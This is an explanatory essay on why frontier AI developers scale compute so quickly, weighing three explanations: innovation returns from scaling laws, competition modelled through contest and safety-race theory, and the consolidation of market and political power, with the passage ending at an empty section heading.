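A language model first learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This stage is called pretraining. The model's loss is high when it gave little probability to the tokens that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A scaling law describes how the loss falls as compute grows. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model, uses this version:

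L = A × C^(−α) + E

L is the loss and C is the compute. E is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute a developer used, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A sets the size of the rest of the loss, and α sets how quickly that part shrinks as compute increases.

If α is 0.05 and E is ignored, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of 11 percent. The next 11 percent takes ten times as much compute again. The 10,000-fold increase since 2020 would lower the loss by 37 percent, and halving the loss would take about a million times the original compute.

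These returns look poor partly because the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict. Even a weak model can guess the word after "United States of". Once a model has learned the easy tokens, much of the remaining improvement has to come from hard ones, such as the result of a calculation or the line of code that fixes a bug, which are often what users pay for.

Small gains in per-step reliability also compound over a long task. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will finish a 50-step task without a mistake about 8 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it will do so about 60 percent of the time.

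A scaling law doesn't predict which abilities a lower loss will bring. The loss tracks performance on useful tasks reasonably well, as Caputo (2025) notes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, but models have sometimes disappointed users and sometimes shown abilities nobody expected. A company can therefore forecast the loss with some confidence, but the commercial return is harder to predict.

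Two papers shaped how developers used these laws. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models and less into more text. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla, finding that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. With 100 times the compute, a developer should train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) explains that the 2020 estimate was off partly because it came from small models.

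### Reinforcement learning, reasoning and agents

By early 2025, pretraining seemed to be running into limits. Caputo cites reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were disappointed with their latest large training runs. Some researchers blamed a shortage of good text. By one estimate, the world had about 300 trillion tokens of it, and leading models already used around 15 trillion. Developers then put more compute into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

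In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, often ones with answers that a computer can check, and the training makes successful kinds of attempts more likely. At first, developers could expand this training with little additional compute. For R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, DeepSeek used only 3.75 percent as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor, o3.

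Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) measuring the returns. They fitted this curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves, R₀ is the share it solved at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, ten times C_mid achieves 91 percent of the possible gain, so further compute can add at most the remaining 9 percent.

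Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and it predicted the second half closely enough to be a good guide for planning. Compute alone could not raise the curve's ceiling, but using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised it from 52 to 61 percent.

Predictions are less reliable outside the subject a model was trained on. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on math, in one case with some coding problems added, and extended the runs to almost twice the compute used to fit its curves. The curves still predicted math scores well but were less accurate for coding and planning.

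Cheng and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning often makes a model more reliable without widening the range of problems it can solve. On most of the math tests, their trained models solved more problems on a single try but fewer when given 1,024 tries. Both measures rose on BoxNet, a task that one of the original models rarely solved. That model's success rate on a single try rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 tries rose from 34 to 51 percent. The balance may be different in frontier models, which are much larger. Reliability is valuable either way, since most users won't try the same question many times.

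A developer can also use more compute while a model answers, by letting it reason for longer or by running several copies at once. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that several agents working in parallel did better than one agent thinking for longer, with a similar wait for the user. A company pays to train a model once, but it pays for reasoning every time the model answers, so it needs more chips as its customers use the model more. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

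Reasoning models brought large gains. Since the first ones appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on the later stages of training a smaller model. This supports the innovation explanation, since a company that only wanted the largest training run would not have made that choice.

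### Algorithmic progress

Developers also learn to get more from the same compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although some of it comes from better data. They usually measure it by how much less training compute a model needs to reach a given level of ability.

Microsoft AI applies the same idea to individual design changes. Its researchers train a model with the change, use the scaling law to estimate how much compute the old design would need to reach the same loss, and divide that by the compute they actually used. A result of 1.3 means the old design would need 30 percent more compute. The result can depend on whether they count calculations or training time. One design was 3 percent better by the first measure but clearly worse by the second.

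Estimates for the whole field vary widely:

- *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a statistical model to data on about 230 language models. Its central estimate was that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell to a third each year.
- *The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrived at about threefold a year, by taking the falling prices of open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware.
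- *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* found only about 1.6-fold a year with the data and model size held fixed.
- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, but with a likely range from twofold to fiftyfold.

The fastest estimates imply larger gains than changes in model design seem to explain. If efficiency had risen tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Epoch AI suggests that much of the gain came from better training data, and that some methods save more compute the larger the model is.

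Gundlach and colleagues tested the second idea by removing modern improvements from small models one at a time. An earlier estimate had put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold, but the improvements they tested accounted for less than tenfold. They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from about 6-fold to 26-fold as they increased compute 30-fold. They extended these trends to 2023 compute levels and attributed 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct (on a logarithmic scale) to the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. This extrapolation is very long, because their largest experiments used about a hundred-thousandth as much compute as the models they drew conclusions about.

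More direct evidence comes from developers, who report that they can't judge many ideas without large experiments. Microsoft AI found that the benefits of new designs and datasets often shrink as compute grows, so it tests them on increasingly large models. Khatri and colleagues found a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where methods that looked better with little compute could be worse with more. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research compute for research and experiments rather than for the final training of its models, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

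A developer therefore needs compute to find better methods as well as to use them. This weakens the objection that a company interested in innovation would hire more researchers and buy fewer chips, because the researchers would soon be waiting for chips. It also means that more efficient methods don't necessarily reduce demand for compute. Meta reported that its new training methods matched its previous model's abilities with less than a tenth of the compute, and it is still building one of the world's largest data centers.

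### Evidence that scaling pays

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, 2026) attributes 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance at the frontier to training compute. This strongly supports the innovation explanation, but companies with more compute may also have better data and engineers, and a statistical comparison can't fully separate these effects. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Compute seems to matter a great deal over several years and less from one model to the next.

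Customers are paying for the improvements. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Anthropic's part of the total is somewhat inflated relative to OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies while OpenAI counts only its own share. Some of the growth also comes from new customers for existing abilities. You and Bye describe a loop in which better models bring in revenue, which pays for the compute to train still better ones.

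Anthropic's revenue had reportedly reached an annual rate of $65 billion by the end of July, compared with the roughly $40 billion a year it was spending on compute in the following months. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, while its revenue was running at a little over $40 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue could therefore cover its compute, though not necessarily its other costs, while OpenAI still depended partly on investors who expected more growth.

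Researchers are also finding new uses for the models. Epoch AI found that 25 percent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4 percent in April. Authors may simply have become more willing to disclose it, but 6 percent of the August papers credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

### What the returns don't explain

Good returns give a developer a reason to scale up, but not necessarily to do it this fast. Suppose a training run would cost $1 billion today. If chip performance per dollar improves by 49 percent a year, the same run would cost about $670 million next year. If better methods also cut the compute required to a third, the cost would fall to about $220 million. A developer in no hurry would often wait for the lower cost.

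However, the better methods may never arrive if nobody runs large experiments, and a company that waits loses a year of sales. Anthropic's annual revenue rate grew by more than $50 billion in the first seven months of 2026, so a year's delay could easily have cost it more than the $780 million in this example. But a developer with no competitors could make many of those sales a year later, so much of the value of being early comes from the risk of losing customers to competitors.

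The innovation explanation also does not easily account for secrecy. If developers only wanted better models, they could save each other a great deal of compute by publishing their failed experiments. Microsoft AI described its methods at length but withheld the full list of its training data, partly for competitive reasons. Mertens found that 14 to 18 percent of performance differences across all the models studied were company-specific, so developers do have something to protect.

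A scaling law also doesn't explain why a few private companies do most of the scaling, since it would work just as well for a university or a government with enough chips. Khatri and colleagues complain that the need for large experiments "sidelines most of the academic community". When physics experiments became too expensive for a single university, physicists built shared particle accelerators with public money, whereas the leading AI developers mostly run their largest experiments separately.

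## Competition as an explanation of frontier scaling

Rivalry may explain much of the speed of frontier scaling, because a developer with no competitors could often wait for cheaper chips and better methods. For American developers, that rivalry could be with one another or with China. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers.

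### Company rivalry and state rivalry

Companies and states have different reasons to compete. OpenAI worries about losing customers, researchers and investors to Google or Anthropic, while the US government worries about losing power to China. A Chinese developer can matter in both rivalries. An American executive who cuts prices because of DeepSeek is responding to a business competitor, regardless of their views on the Chinese government.

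American developers keep secrets from one another, which points to rivalry between companies. If they mainly wanted their country to win, they would have good reason to pool their chips and results, provided they could keep them from China.

The timing of early releases also suggests rivalry between companies. Google announced its chatbot Bard on February 6, 2023, just over two months after ChatGPT came out and one day before Microsoft presented a version of Bing built on an OpenAI model. OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, the same day Anthropic released Claude. No Chinese company had released a comparable chatbot by then. But competition from a Chinese company can also speed up releases. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Altman called it "invigorating to have a new competitor" and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

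Rivalry between companies explains hiring even better. In 2025 Meta set up a superintelligence lab and recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Moving a researcher from one California company to another can help Meta a lot but adds little to America's lead over China.

Simulations give weaker evidence. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the recollections of people who had run 43 sessions of a role-playing game about AI. In the game, races generally developed between technology companies, which stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. The companies then typically sided with their own governments, forming an American and a Chinese bloc. But the designers set the game up to resemble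 a race, so it can't show whether one would have started without that setup.

### A contest for a fixed prize

Economists use contest models for situations in which several parties spend money to win something and the losers don't get their money back, such as lobbying or a lawsuit. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, surveys these models. In a simple one, n equal companies compete for a prize worth V, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If one company spends x and its rivals together spend Y, its expected profit is:

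V × x / (x + Y) − x

The company keeps spending until another dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when:

V × Y / (x + Y)² = 1

Equal companies spend equal amounts, so Y is (n − 1)x and the total is nx. Each company therefore spends (n − 1)V/n². The table shows the results for an illustrative prize of $1 trillion.

| Companies | Each spends | All spend together | Expected profit of each |
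|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250 billion | $500 billion | $250 billion |
| 3 | $222 billion | $667 billion | $111 billion |
| 4 | $187.5 billion | $750 billion | $62.5 billion |

Suppose that three American companies are competing and an equally strong Chinese company joins them. Total spending rises from $667 billion to $750 billion, but the American companies' combined spending falls to $562.5 billion. Each of them spends less because an extra dollar improves its chances less when there is more money in the contest.

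Talk of a race with China can still raise everyone's spending if it makes the prize look larger, because spending is proportional to V. For example, it could persuade executives that the winner will get government protection or help its country gain a decisive strategic advantage. If all four companies thought the prize was worth $1.19 trillion instead of $1 trillion, each would again spend about $222 billion, for a total of about $889 billion.

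These results depend on several assumptions:

- **Equal companies:** All of them value the prize equally and pay the same for chips.
- **Indifference to risk:** They care only about average profit, and they can borrow whatever they need.
- **Money that can't be recovered:** Real data centers can serve customers, or their owners can lease them out, even if the company loses.
- **A fixed prize:** Spending affects who gets the prize but not how much it is worth. The prize can be a market that the companies divide, so the model doesn't require a single winner.
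- **Proportional chances:** Doubling one company's spending doubles its odds against each rival. In Corchón's more general version, spending falls if money matters less to the outcome, which is how the returns to compute enter the model.

The assumption that companies are equal matters most for China. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives the solution for contestants who value the prize differently. If three American companies each value it at $1 trillion, a Chinese company that values it at $667 billion or less will spend nothing. If the Chinese company values it at $800 billion, it will spend about $83 billion and each American company will spend about $208 billion. Higher chip costs have a similar effect to a lower valuation. In this model, export controls that weaken a Chinese rival would therefore make American companies spend more.

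The contest model also predicts that a company with no rivals would spend nothing, which is plainly wrong for a company that can sell a better product. *Power Couple?* (2026), a theoretical study of AI growth and renewable energy, finds nearly the opposite. In its setup, two developers first choose how capable to make their models and then set prices. A dominant developer has a stronger incentive to expand its compute than competing developers do, because competition reduces the returns to scale.

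Very high spending alone is weak evidence of competition. Kuhle (2026), in *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race*, notes that Google planned $185 billion of capital spending for 2026 after a cash flow of $165 billion in 2025, and sees this as a sign that companies are spending about as much as they can finance. In Kuhle's model, profits can rise so steeply with an AI model's ability that a company invests as much as it can borrow, even without a rival. Rivalry adds a further reason to overinvest, because part of each company's gain comes at the others' expense.

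### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of how competition could make AI development more dangerous. In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

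A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's ability, including its own, a team that makes a small cut to its safety level, s, raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, the range of abilities. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, where e is the level of enmity. But with n teams, it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), and teams choose full safety if that figure is above 1. More teams or more enmity therefore reduce safety, and a wider range of abilities increases it.

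The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to the case where μ is 1.

| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% risk | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The race is always safest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's ability, because a team that knows it is weak will gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut safety to stay ahead. But knowing everyone's ability can be safer than knowing only one's own, as the last two columns show. More teams can reduce the risk if μ is high and each team knows only its own ability, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With a μ of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3 percent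 for two teams and about 1.3 percent for five.

The race narrative could raise enmity by presenting a Chinese victory as a catastrophe. But teams in this model can't buy ability, so the model is better at explaining why rivals might take more risks than at explaining why they buy more chips.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed. Once there are enough companies in the model, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would also hurt a company that had stayed out of the race, so the company may as well try to win.

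Few experiments have tested such models on people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants each play at least five rounds against an opponent. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them a step and a half. Unsafe choices also had a higher immediate payoff, but they increased the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

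The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no difference. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. In a later, exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Every pair competed under the same rules, so the experiment can't show how players would have behaved without a race.

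### When rivals might slow down

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change how fast they develop their technology at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than the companies' top speed. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. A company earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does.

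The companies can race at full speed or pace themselves, which from a safe, even start means keeping level with safety. Suppose that safety advances at half their top speed, that one unit of a company's own progress raises the logarithm of its profit by 2, and that one unit of its rival's progress lowers it by 1. Two companies that race gain 0.5 in profit growth compared with two that pace themselves. But a company that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up 1. The outcome depends on how these numbers compare with the disaster risk from racing, measured as a constant rate:

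- **Below 0.5:** Racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither company gains by changing its behavior alone. Lasting restraint from a safe, even start is not, and both companies are better off racing.
- **Between 0.5 and 1:** Racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both companies prefer pacing, but neither wants to slow down if the other always races.
- **Above 1:** Pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, although a leader that starts far enough ahead of safety may still race on.

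Two companies racing at full speed may therefore be trapped, or they may think the risk is low, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Amodei said he would prefer that as well. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both answers as a sign that each company would slow down if the others did. If they meant it, that would put them in the middle case. Neither answer shows whether they were thinking of American or Chinese competitors.

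Racing to Ruin models companies that decide when to stop developing a technology and cannot restart. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, and both know their rival is rational, they develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but not beyond a definite limit. In several versions of the model, that limit is close to the monopolist's stopping point, so competition adds little. But if each company thinks its rival is likely to be one that never stops, both keep going until disaster strikes. Presenting China as a rival that will never slow down could therefore make American restraint less likely, even if the description is wrong.

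In Armstrong's model, teams can use information only to judge how much risk to take. In Fudenberg and Koh's, companies can respond to what they see, so hiding new AI models for longer generally makes restraint harder to sustain. Both papers are purely theoretical and don't estimate real companies' profits or risks. Both groups of researchers think their results may also apply to the United States and China. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2026) models those two countries directly, but the US government doesn't set OpenAI's or Google's research budget.

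### Gan's breakdown of the incentive to race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the incentive to race. In the paper's model, three American companies start with AI that can automate the engineering work of machine learning and move toward AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses what share of its compute to devote to making its models more capable. Reaching that level sooner improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any one company destroys the value of all three.

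Moving more slowly gives safety research time to reduce the danger. Gan asks how large that reduction must be before a company accepts another month's delay. With N companies, the answer is:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, which reflects a preference for earlier profits. κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the industry will be worth. In Gan's main case, the required reduction is about 8.3 percentage points of cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added together). It has three parts:

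- **Impatience:** 0.25 points, because later profits are worth less.
- **Shared danger:** 0.5 points, because each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.
- **The contest:** 7.5 points, because delay lowers its chance of winning the prize.

| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
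| They act separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the same share for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But if each company first has to take into account all the danger it creates, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest after that closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The average of these two shares is 65 percent. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead, the average falls to 44 percent.

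None of these numbers measures what real companies do. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of companies from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the discount rate, the size of the prize and the 50 percent research share, then calibrated κ so that racing companies would choose exactly that share. At that value of κ, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.

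Gan's model attributes to competition whatever part of the assumed speed impatience and shared danger can't explain. It leaves out revenue earned along the way, so if real companies hurry partly to sell better AI models sooner, it attributes that to competition too. The model shows how competition could explain very fast development, but it can't show that competition explains it better than innovation does.

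Gan's model also differs from the simple contest because adding rivals makes each company spend more of its compute on capability research. The share is 11 percent with two companies, 50 percent with three, and the maximum of 95 percent with four. The companies divide chips they already have, so they don't save money by holding back, and each counts a smaller share of the danger as their number grows. This result assumes that adding companies doesn't increase the total danger at a given research share. If each new company adds its own danger, the others may do less research after it joins.

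### Scaling before and after DeepSeek

American developers were scaling up well before they had strong Chinese competitors. Training compute was already growing rapidly in 2022, when some experts still thought China was years behind, and OpenAI's plans for enormous data centers also predate DeepSeek's R1. Google was a greater competitive threat to a company that was perhaps months ahead of it and years ahead of its Chinese rivals.

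This is good evidence that Chinese competitors didn't start the scaling, but weaker evidence that the race narrative didn't, since that narrative was already circulating in 2017.

Training compute grew little in the year after DeepSeek released R1, according to Epoch AI. If Chinese competition had become the main reason for scaling in 2025, the largest training runs should have grown especially fast during that period. The largest technology companies sharply raised their total spending, but AI revenue was also growing quickly, so it is unclear from the increase whether they were responding to DeepSeek, one another or their customers.

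In the simple contest model, each company spends less when another joins. Since 2023 Elon Musk's xAI and several Chinese developers have joined, yet the established companies have greatly increased their spending. For the model to fit, they must now expect a far larger prize than before. Talk of China could have contributed to that, but the growth in AI revenue is reason enough to expect a larger prize.

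Company rivalry explains the pace of scaling since ChatGPT better than it explains why scaling began. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it had hardly any customers to lose and few competitors selling similar products. But its researchers had just published evidence that larger models made better predictions.

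## Consolidation of power as an explanation of frontier scaling

Developers may also keep scaling because winning would give them a market that few others can afford to enter and make governments dependent on them. Consolidation of power is the gathering of market, political or military influence in a few companies or governments. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* calls AI "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech", which could describe either a motive for building AI or a result of it.

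In the strong form of the explanation, companies scale to shut out rivals and gain political influence. In the weak form, they scale for other reasons, such as better products or fear of a competitor, and power concentrates as a result. The weak form is easier to support, but it describes a consequence of scaling and helps explain scaling only if concentration then gives the largest companies another reason to expand.

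Internal documents would be the best evidence of intent. Anthropic's pitch deck comes close, because it was written to persuade investors that the leading companies would soon be too far ahead for anyone to catch, and that this was a reason to invest. But start-ups tend to make such promises when they need money. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public is more defensive. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company plans to have AI build better AI, and claims that it will lose to its rivals if this fails.

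Companies' behavior can also help distinguish the two forms. A company that wanted to exclude rivals would sometimes give up profit to do so, for example by refusing to rent them chips or by buying capacity just to keep it from them. A company with other motives would sell to a rival whenever the price was good. Google's sales of computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models compete with its own, fit the weak form better.

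### Barriers to entry

A developer has to pay for training before it knows what the model will earn. If two companies each spend $10 billion on a model, and one has 500 million users while the other has 10 million, the first spends $20 per user and the second $1,000. Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that such an advantage tends to grow because the revenue from better models pays for more compute.

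In another article, Marciniak cites Stanford figures showing that industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 percent in 2023. This shows that universities have fallen behind, but not that a few companies have got ahead of other companies.

Chips and cloud services are a second barrier. Most developers rent computing power, and once they have adapted their data, security and staff training to one cloud, moving to another is expensive. Nvidia's chips depend on its own software, CUDA, which makes it harder to switch to another chipmaker. Newer cloud companies can also depend on established ones. According to the AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, CoreWeave's 2025 share offering showed that it relied almost entirely on Microsoft and other large technology companies it was trying to compete with.

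The largest companies also have data and ways of reaching users that start-ups lack. Google can put its Gemini models into its search engine, and a federal court ruled in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in search. Microsoft can add its Copilot assistant to software that offices already use. Meta can draw on the photos and videos that people post on Facebook and Instagram. These advantages aren't decisive. OpenAI became a leading developer without a search engine or an office suite, though it needed Microsoft's money and data centers.

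All these barriers would exist whatever the companies intended, so they are evidence for the weak form only.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Cloud companies and chipmakers have invested in AI developers that then spend heavily on their services. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached certain milestones, on top of the $8 billion it had already invested. In return, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's cloud business, AWS, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. That is more than three times the $33 billion Amazon will have invested if it pays the full amount.

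Anthropic gets scarce chips and money to help pay for them, while Amazon gets a large customer and a share of that customer's growth. A smaller cloud company that can't afford to invest billions in a developer may lose that developer's business even if its service is as good.

These contracts also give Anthropic a reason to keep scaling, because it has to pay for the capacity whether or not it uses it. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon at least $110 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion. It owes the money only as the suppliers deliver the capacity. Rijo (2026) adds in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Notes worth $42 billion with the chip designer Broadcom cover Anthropic's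 chip rent. Their 9 percent interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, and at that rate a debt grows by more than half in five years.

The Amazon deal doesn't look like an attempt to take control of Anthropic or cut off other suppliers. Amazon caps its stake at 12 percent, and Anthropic also buys from Amazon's two largest cloud competitors.

OpenAI has made similar deals. *AI and the American Dream* (Myers West, 2026), testimony to a Senate committee, lists OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Microsoft, which owns 26 percent of OpenAI. Nvidia announced a $100 billion investment in OpenAI and a plan for 10 gigawatts of data centers that would use Nvidia chips. Under its chip deal with AMD, by contrast, OpenAI can acquire 10 percent of its supplier. Myers West warns that if OpenAI's revenue falls short, it will default on its commitments to several companies that also have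 deals with one another.

### Becoming too important to fail

A company whose collapse would badly hurt the rest of the economy can borrow more cheaply if lenders expect the government to rescue it, and the extra borrowing makes the company even more important to the economy.

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, called for a government "backstop", a guarantee that would shift some of the risk of AI investment to taxpayers. The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* links the request to the aim of keeping America's technological lead over China. Friar retreated after a public outcry, and Altman distanced himself from the idea. Weeks later David Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of GDP growth and that "a reversal would risk recession". Sacks didn't promise a rescue, but his remark may well have encouraged lenders.

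Myers West argues that a bailout is already under way. Her examples include a $1 billion federal loan to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, which will power Microsoft's data centers, and the use of federal land for data centers. These are subsidies rather than a bailout, and the loan is small compared with the roughly $131 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent on data centers in the first quarter of 2026.

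The AI Now Institute, which Myers West helps to lead, argues that the race narrative connects companies' market power to their political power. In its account, a company the government regards as vital to beating China gets public support and can portray demands for accountability as attacks on the national interest. It becomes "not just too big, but too strategically important, to fail". The institute says companies first used the narrative mainly against regulation, and governments later also used it to justify subsidies and export controls.

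The institute concedes that the narrative can hurt large companies too, since chip controls cost both Nvidia and Oracle sales. The protection therefore seems to depend less on a company's size than on whether its interests match the government's current strategy. Appeals to competition with China have also failed several times in disputes over AI safety rules, most clearly when the Senate rejected the moratorium on state laws.

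### What competition authorities have done

American authorities have scrutinized the largest AI companies on antitrust grounds, although most of that work is unfinished. If the race narrative shielded these companies from antitrust, we would expect the authorities to have left them alone.

| Date | Authority | Action | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Staff report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers | Published; not a ruling |
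| May 2026 | FTC | Reported investigation of the chip designer Arm | Open |
| October 2026 | US Department of Justice | Inquiry into Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face | Open |
| December 2026 | European Commission | Stricter rules for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services | Decided; Amazon plans to appeal |

The FTC (2025) studied partnerships involving Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, the three companies to which Anthropic now owes at least $276 billion.

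The European decision goes furthest. On December 8, 2026, the Commission designated AWS and Microsoft's Azure as "gatekeepers" under the EU's Digital Markets Act and gave Amazon and Microsoft six months to comply, according to Euronews' *EU brings Amazon and Microsoft cloud services under Big Tech rules* (2026). A gatekeeper is a platform that businesses rely on to reach their customers. The designation is not a finding that either company broke the law.

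The European Commission had set out its reasoning in June in *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026). Neither AWS nor Azure met the law's numerical thresholds, but both had held their leading positions for years and seemed to benefit from high switching costs. AI tools and partnerships had become decisive in businesses' choice of cloud provider, and the two services appeared to keep much of the new AI demand within their own ecosystems. AWS called the final decision "wrong on the facts and the law", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU tightens competition rules for Amazon, Microsoft cloud services*.

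The American inquiry into Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models, could reveal more about Nvidia's intent. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to pay $12.93 billion for the site. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) puts the site's annual revenue at $150 million, about 1/86 of the price. Officials are asking whether Nvidia could use the site to tie developers to its own chips, and Nvidia has promised to keep it open to other companies' hardware. The price suggests that Nvidia expects much more from the site than its current sales, but it may simply expect more open models to increase demand for chips. If Nvidia later made rival chips harder to use on the site, that would be good evidence for the strong form of the consolidation explanation.

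So far the EU has reached a decision and the American agencies have mostly asked questions, which fits the AI Now Institute's argument. But the EU also has a law designed for such cases. In 2021 and 2022, Congress considered antitrust bills aimed at large technology companies and passed none of the main ones, after opponents argued that they would weaken the United States against China. The narrative may have protected companies more by helping to defeat these bills than by stopping investigations under existing law.

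### Whether dominance makes a company scale more

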